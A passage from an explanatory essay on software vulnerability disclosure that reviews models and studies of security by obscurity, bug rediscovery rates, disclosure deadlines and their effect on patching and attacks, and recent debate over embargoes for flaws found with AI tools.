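If each side has a 10% chance per day, for example, the defenders win about 47% of the races (0.09/0.19). Recruiting more defenders raises q̂, but each recruit adds less than the last because several people may find the same flaw on the same day. However many defenders there are, their probability of winning can't exceed 1 − p̂, because even if they are certain to find the flaw on the first day (q̂ = 1), the attackers may also find it that day.

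Härtig and colleagues applied the formula to an invented program with a million lines of code, 15 vulnerabilities and 500 attackers. They took the number of vulnerabilities from published error rates, but the number of attackers is a guess because they found no conclusive studies of it. The defenders have to win all 15 races. In one open-source case, each person has a 0.005% chance per day of finding a particular flaw, so the chance that at least one of the 500 attackers finds it on a given day, p̂, is about 2.47%. The defenders' chance of winning is therefore at most 97.53% for one flaw and 0.9753¹⁵, or about 69%, for all 15.

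The next table gives the number of defenders needed if each has a 0.001% chance per day of finding a particular flaw. In the top row, only defenders have the source code, and attackers are ten times slower. In the bottom row, the program is open and both sides are equally fast.

| Advantage from having the source | Defenders needed for a 60% chance of winning every race | Defenders needed for a 90% chance |
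|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1,455 | 7,360 |
| Fivefold | 2,931 | 15,309 |
| Twofold | 7,501 | 43,869 |
| None (open source) | 15,630 | 124,176 |

To have a 90% chance, the open project needs 124,176 defenders, about 17 times as many as the closed one, and few projects could find that many people to search their code. Härtig and colleagues concluded that open source is not intrinsically more secure and that obscurity can be an effective deterrent.

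### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling exists because attackers win ties, and the number of ties depends on how long a step lasts. Suppose the same people search the same program at the same speed, but each step lasts half a day. Everyone's chance per step falls from 0.005% to 0.0025%, and the ceiling for all 15 flaws rises from 69% to about 83%. With hourly steps, it is over 98%.

The step makes most sense as the time defenders need to respond after they find a flaw. If they need a week, attackers have seven days to find the same flaw, even if the defenders spot it immediately. The ceiling then drops from 69% to about 7%. Härtig and colleagues suggested extending the model to give attackers a longer head start, which has this effect. But they also called obscurity the only effective deterrent in cases where the ceiling was too low. That doesn't follow if the response time can change,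 because a project can raise the ceiling by fixing flaws faster as well as by hiding its code.

If the response is instant, there is no ceiling and only the two sides' search speeds matter. The closed project in the 90% example would need about 7,100 defenders and the open one about 71,000, exactly ten times as many. So openness helps defenders in this model if it multiplies the number of equally capable defenders by more than it multiplies the attackers' speed.

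### Who defends closed software?

This result depends heavily on who counts as a defender. Härtig and colleagues assumed that everyone outside a closed-source company is either an attacker or a bystander. They left out honest outsiders who test the finished program without its source code, for example by fuzzing, which means feeding it many odd or malformed inputs. Yet they described fuzzing as a powerful method for attackers and mentioned a month-long project that quickly found many flaws in web browsers this way.

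Their closed program therefore belongs in the top right cell of the table for Anderson's theorem, where the testers have the code and the attackers don't. Anderson thought outsiders did most of the useful testing. If they did all of it, the lack of source code would slow both sides tenfold and the factor would cancel, as in his theorem. Most companies have both employees and outsiders looking for flaws, so the benefit of secrecy should lie between the two results.

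The Dresden model also gives the open and closed versions the same number of flaws and attackers, and leaves out dishonest employees who can read secret code. It stops when somebody finds the flaw, so it doesn't cover the time before a fix is released. A company that knows about a flaw but holds the fix for a larger update gives attackers more time, and may lose the advantage it gained from secrecy. Härtig and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they were not arguing for abandoning open source. They pointed out, for instance, that open source lets a government check software from a country it distrusts.

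Neither model explains why people search one program rather than another. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose their targets. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, while criminals exploit or sell them. Closed systems are harder to examine, and criminals usually earn more from a flaw than honest hackers do.

For example, suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 3 to an honest hacker, and examining the closed system costs 4. If two equally skilled hackers both search the open system, each has half a chance of finding its flaw first, so the criminal can expect 5 and the honest hacker 1.5. The criminal would do better to search the closed system alone and earn 10 − 4 = 6. The honest hacker, who would report the flaw if he found it, would lose 1 by doing the same, so secrecy deters him from searching the closed system and he stays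 with the open one.

Park and Park proved that this happens more generally. With enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be the first to find flaws in closed systems than in open ones, even when the rewards vary from person to person. In their examples, where a fifth of hackers are criminals, the number of hackers needed ranges from 6 to 4,303. These are cautious upper estimates, and the highest is for a case in which honest hackers earn almost as much as criminals. They called theirs the first rigorous model of security by obscurity, although Anderson and the Dresden group had published mathematical models of closely related questions many years earlier.

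The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems without effort or expense. If everybody faces even a little, the result may not hold when hackers are very numerous, because only the most motivated will search open or closed systems. Park and Park expect the result to hold for realistic numbers of hackers, but they have not proved this. Their definition of openness also includes promises not to sue researchers and payments for reports. A company could offer both and still keep its source code secret, which would make searching more attractive to honest hackers without making it easier for criminals. The model does not treat this case separately.

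## How often do attackers find the same flaw independently?

Whether Ines was right to report the flaw in Lantern depends largely on whether attackers would soon have found it without her. The models of Anderson and the Dresden group can't settle this, because they take the attackers' chance of finding a flaw as an input.

### Rescorla's case for keeping quiet

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), worked out when reporting a flaw does more good than harm. If a researcher finds the flaw first, the vendor usually publishes a notice and a patch together. Attackers then learn of the flaw and break into machines that have not yet been patched. Rescorla called the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, he and his associates exploit it secretly until somebody notices, at a cost of C_priv. The vendor then publishes a patch, and the same break-ins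 into unpatched machines follow.

A researcher who reports the flaw therefore causes C_pub for certain. One who keeps quiet causes no damage unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has probability p_r. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if:

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose the public phase leads to 100 break-ins, and a secret phase would lead to another 100. In that case, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 50%. If the chance is 10%, the secret phase would have to cause more than 900 break-ins for reporting to be worthwhile. Rescorla thought the secret phase usually did less damage than the public phase, because fewer attackers know about the flaw and a large wave of break-ins would soon reveal it.

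Nobody keeps a record of what attackers find in secret, so Rescorla estimated p_r from depletion, the fall in the number of flaws left to find. If two people each find ten flaws at random in a program that has 100, they will have one in common on average. In a program with 10,000 flaws, the average overlap is 0.01. If a program has few flaws, the number of new reports should also fall each year.

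Rescorla searched ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities, for a decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered. He examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Red Hat Linux 7.0 with 51, and found no reliable downward trend in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He therefore could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the rate is constant, the supply of flaws is practically endless, p_r (the probability of rediscovery) is close to zero, and almost every disclosure adds break-ins without preventing any.

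When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws he could date, he did find a decline, but he warned that this method exaggerated it. He gave the half-life of a flaw as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while his fitted curve implies about 2.8. Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, he argued, most people would rather suffer the damage later than now. If they discount future harm by 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker costs at least 12% more than discovery by a researcher. If they discount it by 12% a year, the difference has to be about 52%.

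Rescorla did not prove that the rate was constant. A program with 51 known flaws has so few in each quarter that random variation could hide a substantial decline, and he admitted that his data were "in quite bad shape". He also left out the pressure that publicity puts on vendors, because he knew of no good data on it. Schneier's defence of disclosure relies on that pressure. Rescorla's conclusion covered routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and he still saw value in research into new kinds.

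### Objections to random discovery

Rescorla announced his paper on Bugtraq in January 2004. In the thread *Paper announcement* (2004), Benjamin Franz disputed the assumption that secret exploitation does less damage. He said that one fast worm could do as much damage as thousands or millions of smaller attacks, so a single worm built on a secret flaw could reverse Rescorla's result. Franz acknowledged that worms could also exploit published flaws, as SQL Slammer had, and thought there were too many unknowns to draw any good conclusion.

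Oliver Friedrichs, of the security company Symantec, objected that Rescorla had counted flaws without considering how hard they were to find. In the early 1990s, a researcher could find simple memory errors in the most common internet programs. By 2004, people had found most of the easy flaws in the programs they had examined closely, and were finding much subtler ones. Friedrichs also pointed out that one person finding 30 flaws in ten years is different from 200 people finding 30 in one year. The number of reports may therefore stay constant even as software improves, if more people are searching with greater skill.

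Christopher Cramer, a security officer at Duke University, questioned whether people find flaws at random, because when researchers recognise a new type of flaw, they all go back to older programs and look for it. He gave the example of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in other visitors' browsers. Reports of it had surged over the previous two years. If honest researchers and attackers are looking for the same type of flaw at the same time, they are much more likely to find the same flaw than Rescorla's calculation suggests.

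Kurt Seifried argued that attackers would keep searching for flaws whether or not searching was a good idea for anyone else. That is true, but Rescorla's formula already allows for it. Keeping quiet about a flaw does harm only if attackers find the same flaw as the researchers. On another mailing list, Jerrold Leichter (2004) quoted a more direct objection from Thor Lancelot Simon, who said that in his long experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find.

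### Counting second reports

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Andy Ozment looked for cases of independent rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins, where Microsoft sometimes credited more than one person with the same flaw. He focused on the period between the first report and the patch, because once a flaw is public, a second finder can't easily show that he found it independently. To exclude people who had worked together, Ozment checked the finders' own notices or wrote to them.

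From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited outside reporters for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, two or three people had reported the flaw independently. In one case, three people reported the same flaw between 6 May and 7 July 2004, and Microsoft released the patch six days after the last report.

The real rate was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited every duplicate and usually took only a few months to release a patch. But the people Ozment counted were reporting flaws to the vendor, and a duplicate report harms nobody. The rate is also well below what Rescorla's formula requires. With a 7.7% chance of rediscovery, the secret phase would have to do 12 times as much damage as the public one for reporting to reduce the total. Attackers have much longer to find a flaw that stays secret for ten years, so the chance of rediscovery over its whole life should be higher. Ozment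 showed that rediscovery was too common to ignore, but did not show that reporting flaws reduces the total damage.

He suggested several reasons why people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and often only a small part of a program matters for security. They also follow one another to new targets. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in the libraries that programs use to process graphics.

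### Does old code run out of flaws?

Ozment also looked for the depletion that Rescorla had failed to find. His first study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, used a small set of flaws, and he soon replaced it with a larger one. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority. If even these developers' work produced no measurable improvement, the work of others was unlikely to.

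Ozment and Schechter collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, a period that covered 15 versions of the system. They searched the old source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered it. This avoided a problem with Rescorla's data, which often listed a flaw only under recent versions and so made it look younger than it was.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the code when the study began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second (one is missing from this count). The drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and one fitted the data acceptably. Using it, they estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, and that the expected rate of reports had fallen from one every 20 days to one every 42.

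OpenBSD's old code seemed to be running out of flaws, but very slowly. Half of the reported flaws in that code took at least 2.6 years to find. Programmers also kept adding new flaws (53 of the 140 arrived with later code), so OpenBSD could lose its old flaws and still have others.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports would fall if researchers lost interest in the old code, even if it was no safer. If they searched harder every year, as Friedrichs believed, the code improved more than the decline in reports suggests. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the web browser Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

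These results weaken Rescorla's argument that the supply of flaws may be practically endless. But the supply shrinks so slowly that rediscovery rates could still be low, and the rate of depletion is only weak evidence of how often an attacker finds a particular flaw.

### Two rates from 2017

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) extended Ozment's method to 2,679 mostly high- or critical-severity flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties reported it before its patch became public. This happened to 340 flaws, or 12.7%.

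An earlier version put yearly rediscovery higher, at 15% to 20%, based on more than 4,300 flaws, according to Naked Security. Cybersecpolitics (2017), a security blog, objected that professional testers would find 5% believable but would suspect a mistake at 20%. The blogger checked the published data and found that they did not support the result. Herr and colleagues discovered that they had counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated by itself, as well as repeated reports from the same person. Removing these lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

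The other study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), came from RAND, an American research organisation. It used a private collection of over 200 zero-days, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The collection covered 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reported that other people had discovered 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a zero-day lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

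| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 200 zero-days in a private collection | 2,679 flaws reported to four software projects |
| What counts as rediscovery | The flaw becomes publicly known | A second party reports the flaw before the patch is public |
| Rate | 5.7% after a year | 12.7% overall: OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9% |
| Expected rediscoveries among 100 flaws kept secret for a year | About 6 | About 13, or 22 at Android's rate |

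Much of the difference comes from the samples. Herr and colleagues studied reported flaws in popular programs, where many researchers were searching at once, often with the same fuzzing tools. They counted a flaw found by both Google's own fuzzer and an outsider as a rediscovery, which is reasonable because attackers can use fuzzers too. RAND studied flaws from a private collection. People who collect flaws for later use have good reason to prefer ones that others are unlikely to find.

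Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart could see a second discovery only when it became public, so they would have missed a criminal or a foreign government that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues stopped counting when the patch came out, which in an open-source project may be a week after the first report. Their 12.7% is therefore not strictly a yearly rate, and the 13 in the table may be too low for flaws of this kind that stay secret for a full year. Projects also lose track of duplicates. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only Mehta in its records.

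Even the lower rate matters to someone who keeps many flaws secret. If each of 100 flaws has a 5.7% chance of rediscovery, and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them stay secret for a year is about 0.3%. Most of them will still stay secret, some perhaps for a very long time. At a steady 5.7% a year, other people would find 56% within 14 years, but RAND observed only 40%, perhaps because the flaws that survive the first few years are harder to find.

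Rescorla's formula gives a less clear answer with RAND's longer period. If attackers rediscover 40% of flaws over 14 years, reporting is worthwhile when the secret phase causes more than 1.5 times as much damage as the public one. This threshold is far lower than the factor of 12 from Ozment's few months of data. However, RAND didn't show that attackers made all the rediscoveries.

### Searching with the same AI tools

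These rates date from before many people could ask the same few AI models to search the same code. Douglas Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, an open-source file-sharing program, were being reported more than once, while the invalid reports were all wrong in different ways. He was replying to Clemens Lang, who had seen several independent groups using language models report the same flaw during its embargo.

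Linux developers received two reports of the same flaw within nine hours. The flaw was in their code for ESP, a protocol that encrypts network traffic. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained about duplicate reports.

These are anecdotes, and Bagnall offered only a rough impression of one project, without a count or a period. A rate of one third is about 2.6 times what Herr and colleagues found, but better record-keeping or more people searching could explain part of the increase, along with the tools. The duplicates also come from people who report their findings, so they are only indirect evidence about attackers.

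Still, the duplicates make Rescorla's assumption of random discovery much harder to defend for flaws that AI models can find. Researchers and attackers who give the same model the same code are likely to find some of the same flaws. This strengthens Cramer's objection, because a new model can reveal many types of flaw at once. Lang took the duplicates as support for treating AI-found flaws as already public, which would leave little reason for a long embargo. Flaws that the models miss may stay secret as long as they did before.

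### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The American government uses some vulnerabilities for spying and law enforcement. When its agencies learn of a flaw, officials from several of them use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret. If they tell the vendor, the government eventually loses the use of the flaw. If they keep it secret, somebody else may find it and attack Americans. Unlike Ines, they also have to consider the intelligence they could collect by keeping quiet.

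A low rediscovery rate favours keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws held by the National Security Agency (NSA). Trey Herr's team found a higher rate, so he told CyberScoop in July 2017 that the government should keep fewer flaws secret or examine its reasons for doing so more strictly.

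Officials could also interpret the same low rediscovery rate in different ways. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation with Herr and colleagues, Ablon suggested that flaws might last because there were so many of them. Fixing one would then protect people only modestly, since an attacker could find another. Flaws might also last because they were hard to find, in which case keeping one secret would be fairly safe. But she added that even a small chance of rediscovery might be too much. Officials need to estimate the potential damage as well as the rate, because a 6% chance that may be acceptable for a flaw in an obscure program may be reckless for one that could spread a worm through hospitals.

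Researchers have little direct evidence about how often others rediscover flaws the government is keeping secret. The first version of *Taking Stock* suggested that such rediscoveries might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but Herr and colleagues removed that thought experiment when they revised the paper. They also looked at five serious flaws in NSA material leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Someone else had already used one of the five in attacks, and the vendor had patched it, which would be a rediscovery rate of 20%. They warned against relying on this figure, because nobody outside the government knew how many flaws the NSA held or whether these five were typical.

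The leak also exposed flaws that nobody else had found, so the rediscovery rate alone understates the risk of keeping flaws secret. Officials can't safely decide to keep a flaw secret and never review that decision. A flaw that was hard to find in 2017 may be easy for a later AI model to find, and attackers may use that model.

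## Does the threat of publication speed up fixes or bring more attacks?

Rediscovery matters less if the vendor fixes a flaw quickly, because attackers then have less time to find it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu asked how a body such as CERT/CC could hurry a slow vendor. They modelled a planner who sets the publication date and a vendor who then decides when to release the patch.

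Vendors have to spend more to prepare a patch quickly, but users' losses grow while they wait for one. The vendor bears only part of those losses, so it typically takes longer than would be best for everyone. Publishing an unpatched flaw sharply raises the losses, including the vendor's share, which gives the vendor a reason to finish the patch before the publication deadline. If it misses the deadline, however, attackers learn about the flaw while users still have no patch to install.

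An example with invented numbers shows how this can go right or wrong. Suppose users lose $1,000 a day while a flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor compensates users for a quarter of these losses. Preparing a patch in t days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by t, so a patch in 60 days costs $60,000 and one in 120 days costs $30,000.

| Deadline | Day the vendor chooses to release the patch | Cost of preparing it | Users' losses before compensation | Total |
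|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | 38 | $95,000 | $109,000 | $204,000 |

The 60-day deadline works because the vendor meets it, so nobody has to publish an unpatched flaw. With a 30-day deadline, hurrying is so expensive that the vendor chooses to be eight days late, and the total is higher than with no deadline. The vendor must also bear enough of its users' losses. If it paid only a twentieth of them, it would miss the 60-day deadline by 25 days.

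Arora, Telang and Xu also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, as a website owner could by switching off Lantern's picture uploads. Publication harms these users less, so the planner can set a shorter deadline. But this can make things worse overall, because other users have no workaround. Giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models attackers who can search for zero-days themselves and users who decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. In the model, disclosure means releasing the update, which also reveals the flaw. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for zero-days takes attackers little effort, much as reporting a flaw is worthwhile under Rescorla's formula only when rediscovery is likely. AI tools that make searching easier therefore strengthen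 the case for disclosure in this model.

### Do vendors hurry?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, to compare how likely vendors were to release a patch before and after a flaw became public. Publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day before publication, the average wait for a patch would fall from 100 days to about 40.

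Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT had published the flaw, so the pressure to patch seems to depend on who publishes.

This is much better evidence than Schneier's recollections, but the published flaws were not chosen at random. If attacks on a flaw led both to its publication and to a faster fix, some of the difference would not be due to publication. The estimate also mainly measures what vendors did after publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to make them act before it.

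Google's Project Zero provides more direct evidence about deadlines. Its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came. Google Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025) reports that vendors subject to its 90-day rule fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws "under deadline". One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another released security updates twice as regularly.

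The 95.5% includes flaws that vendors fixed during a grace period of up to 14 days, which Project Zero introduced in February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team published the other 60 without a patch. The large number of fixes in the grace period suggests that some vendors were timing their work to the deadline, although the grace period exists partly to allow for monthly updates that fall just after day 90.

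Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws that it reported without a deadline. Software companies may have become faster anyway, and few other researchers have Google's name behind them. The team acknowledges that some vendors gave its reports priority over reports without a deadline. In those cases, part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

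### The 90-day rule and its exceptions

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days after the fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes immediately, unless the vendor has promised one within a short grace period. It publishes the details of a flaw fixed in the grace period by day 120. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days and the grace period is three, but users still get 30 days to install the fix.

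The team made ten exceptions in its first 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors. If a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It says vendors have judged its reports more carefully as a result.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of making it. The announcement gives the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the change for the team, explained that one company often writes a fix that another has to build into its own product. A phone maker, for instance, may take months to include a chip maker's patch. With an early announcement, the phone maker knows to ask about the patch. The trial also covers reports from Big Sleep, Google's AI system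 for finding vulnerabilities.

Willis denied that this would help attackers, since everybody knows that complex software has flaws. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' website Hacker News, one participant disagreed in the case of small open-source projects. A stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could affect security. An attacker who knows that a fix is coming can examine each change as it appears and start writing an exploit before most users have the new version. This objection is much weaker for a large closed product, because outsiders can't watch the developers work.

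The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple's macOS that the team had reported four days earlier. Willis promised to share the findings, which will need to cover both attacks and how fast fixes reach users.

### Do attackers hurry too?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks with honeypots, computers that researchers connect to the internet to attract attacks. Their article, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, compares attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks.

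Attacks also jumped when a vendor patched a previously unpublished flaw, then gradually declined. If the flaw was already public, attacks fell after the patch and later crept up again. This fits the idea that a patch is itself a form of disclosure, so a vendor that publishes only with a patch still gives attackers information. But the data are more than twenty years old, and honeypots mostly catch people who attack any machine they can reach, so they are unlikely to catch a spy using a secret flaw against one company.

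In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied records from 11 million computers owned by ordinary people and running Symantec security software. They searched the records for the first appearance of malicious files that exploited known flaws. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, they had found a zero-day attack that may have gone unnoticed at the time.

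They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before publication, and most hit only a few computers. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Supporters of disclosure can cite the months when attackers exploited flaws that users knew nothing about, while opponents can cite the increase that followed publication.

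Both readings of the figures are correct. An increase from three computers to 300,000 is enormous, but it starts from a very small number, and it does not show how many attacks would have happened if the flaw had stayed secret. The researchers could also see only attacks that left a file Symantec later recognised, and their figures leave out flaws that were never published.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws released straight to the public (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws released through limited disclosure, which gave the vendor time first. They used alerts from several hundred companies' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share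 of the companies. The total number of attacks did not change.

Earlier attacks can do more damage even if there are no more of them, because fewer companies have installed the patch. The effect was also stronger when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. One weakness of the comparison is that finders chose how to publish. Someone may go public straight away because a flaw is easy to exploit, or because he has quarrelled with the vendor. Mitra and Ransbotham adjusted for the differences they could measure, but some can't be measured. Another weakness is that an alert records only an attempted attack, and many attempts fail.

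The evidence on vendors and the evidence on attackers come from different flaws, so nobody can subtract one effect from the other. Publishing without warning the vendor seems to lead to earlier attacks. The threat of publication can speed up a fix without hastening attacks, if the vendor believes the threat and can meet the deadline.

### React2Shell and the dispute over working code

Most of these studies treat disclosure as a single event, but people can publish a warning and a patch without a proof of concept. Project Zero does publish proof-of-concept code. It argues that a typical example exploits only one flaw, while a real attack often needs a chain of several, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could usually have managed without the example. For the same reason, the team believes that occasionally publishing an unfixed flaw neither helps nor hinders attackers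 much in the short term. It says it has seen no substantial difference in how often attackers reuse such flaws, but gives no figures.

React2Shell was much easier for attackers to use. React is a popular set of tools for building websites, and the flaw affected a part that runs on the website's server. An attacker could make the server run his instructions by sending one specially written request, without logging in. Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, which created React, on 29 November 2025. The developers released a patch and a public warning on 3 December, but no exploit. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had advance notice and began blocking the attack on 2 December.

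Amazon's security staff saw groups linked to China trying to exploit the flaw within hours of the warning. Many of the proofs of concept circulating at the time did not work, but some attackers used them anyway. One attacker spent nearly an hour on 4 December correcting failed attempts against a single target. Later that day, about 30 hours after the warning, a researcher known as maple3142 published working code. Davidson then released his own, and widespread break-ins followed, some by people who wanted to use the servers to mine cryptocurrency.

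Attackers had therefore started before reliable exploit code was public. The code probably helped less skilled people join them, but some of those people might have worked out the method from the public patch within another day. We can't tell how many break-ins the code added.

Defenders used the published methods too. Rapid7, a security company, confirmed that maple3142's code worked, which showed its customers that the danger was no longer theoretical. Companies could send a harmless version to their own servers to see which were vulnerable and whether their filters stopped it. But hasty defence could also cause disruption. On 5 December, Cloudflare changed how it inspected requests in order to protect more React sites, and accidentally took down part of its network for about 25 minutes.

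Rapid7's Douglas McKee cites the episode in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He writes that attackers targeted more than 50 organisations within hours of the code's release, though he gives no source. He still favours publication. He argues that well-funded attackers write their own exploits, so withholding code mainly deprives defenders of it, when they could now give it to an AI model and within seconds get rules for detecting the attack.

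McKee concedes that unskilled attackers run code they don't understand. That is the main harm of publishing it, and it remains even if he is right about well-funded attackers. A detection rule also helps only organisations with someone to install it. Cloudflare's early filters suggest a compromise, in which finders give working details to a few companies that protect many websites and delay publishing the code for some days. Smaller security companies outside that group would have to wait for the details.

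### Should AI-found flaws stay under embargo?

Jeremy Stanley handles vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a system for running data centres. On 28 April 2026, he wrote to the oss-security mailing list that he was tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found with AI. His project was receiving a flood of such reports, and he supposed that other people could easily find the same flaws. He also worried that maintainers who used commercial AI services to write fixes might leak the flaws if the companies trained later models on the maintainers' questions.

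Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that developers should consider such flaws "already publicly known". He thought maintainers could use AI on an embargoed flaw only if they ran the model on their own computers. Clemens Lang, of the software company Red Hat, supported him by pointing to duplicate reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, was getting duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix.

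Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, had already changed his practice. He removes unnecessary details from a fix's description, merges the fix and releases a new version because, in his words, "Embargoes now play against security". Users stay exposed while developers wait, and anyone might find the same problem in the meantime.

Greg Dahlman thought this treated very different discoveries alike. Almost anyone could find a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer, but they may not be able to find one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Tarreau answered that a determined attacker could run a small model several times and guide it, and that larger models merely find flaws faster. Neither offered measurements. Someone could test the point by giving small models the code in which large ones have found flaws, and counting how many they find at different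 budgets.

Dahlman also doubted that ending embargoes would help overworked maintainers, because the number of reports would stay the same and each public flaw would become an emergency that interrupts other work. He thought AI had reduced the effort of finding and reporting flaws much faster than the effort of fixing them. He considered leaks through model training a minor concern, because oss-security's associated private lists allow embargoes of 14 days at most, far less than it takes to train a large model.

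Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, favoured shortening embargoes rather than abandoning them. This makes sense when attackers are likely to find a flaw soon. If they have a 1% chance of finding it each day, they have about a 60% chance of finding it during a 90-day embargo, compared with 13% over 14 days and 7% over seven. The embargo still has to be long enough for someone to write and test a fix, which may take an afternoon for Lantern's two-line fix and many months for a processor.

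Douglas Bagnall, who works on Samba, raised the main objection to releasing each fix as soon as it is ready, which is that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit. If one supplier releases a fix on Monday and another on Friday, the second supplier's customers are in danger until Friday, so it is more important than before that everyone patches at the same time. He added that the answer might depend on how people install software. Some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning OpenStack upgrades, while their own computers update small programs automatically. Tarreau's approach suits the small programs better than OpenStack.

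Maintainers who make reports public may also lose some of the people who send them. The operator of ROI AI, a company that had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack, was angry when the project made a serious one public. He said he would not have reported it if he had known the project would do that. He also believed that people were exaggerating the number of duplicates, since OpenStack had not called any of his reports duplicate or invalid.

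The security researcher Anand wanted much faster fixes for closed software too. In Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI*, he argues that the 90-day window protects nobody and that companies should fix every critical flaw at once, as if attackers were already using it. That is sensible advice for a company that can release an update within hours. But a shorter deadline for everyone would lead to the problem shown in the table's 30-day row, where the vendor misses the date and its users suffer. Project Zero has kept its 90 days, even for flaws that Big Sleep finds.

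### Must vendors tell the government first?

Some governments now require vendors to share flaws with officials before the public hears of them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most products with software in them. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

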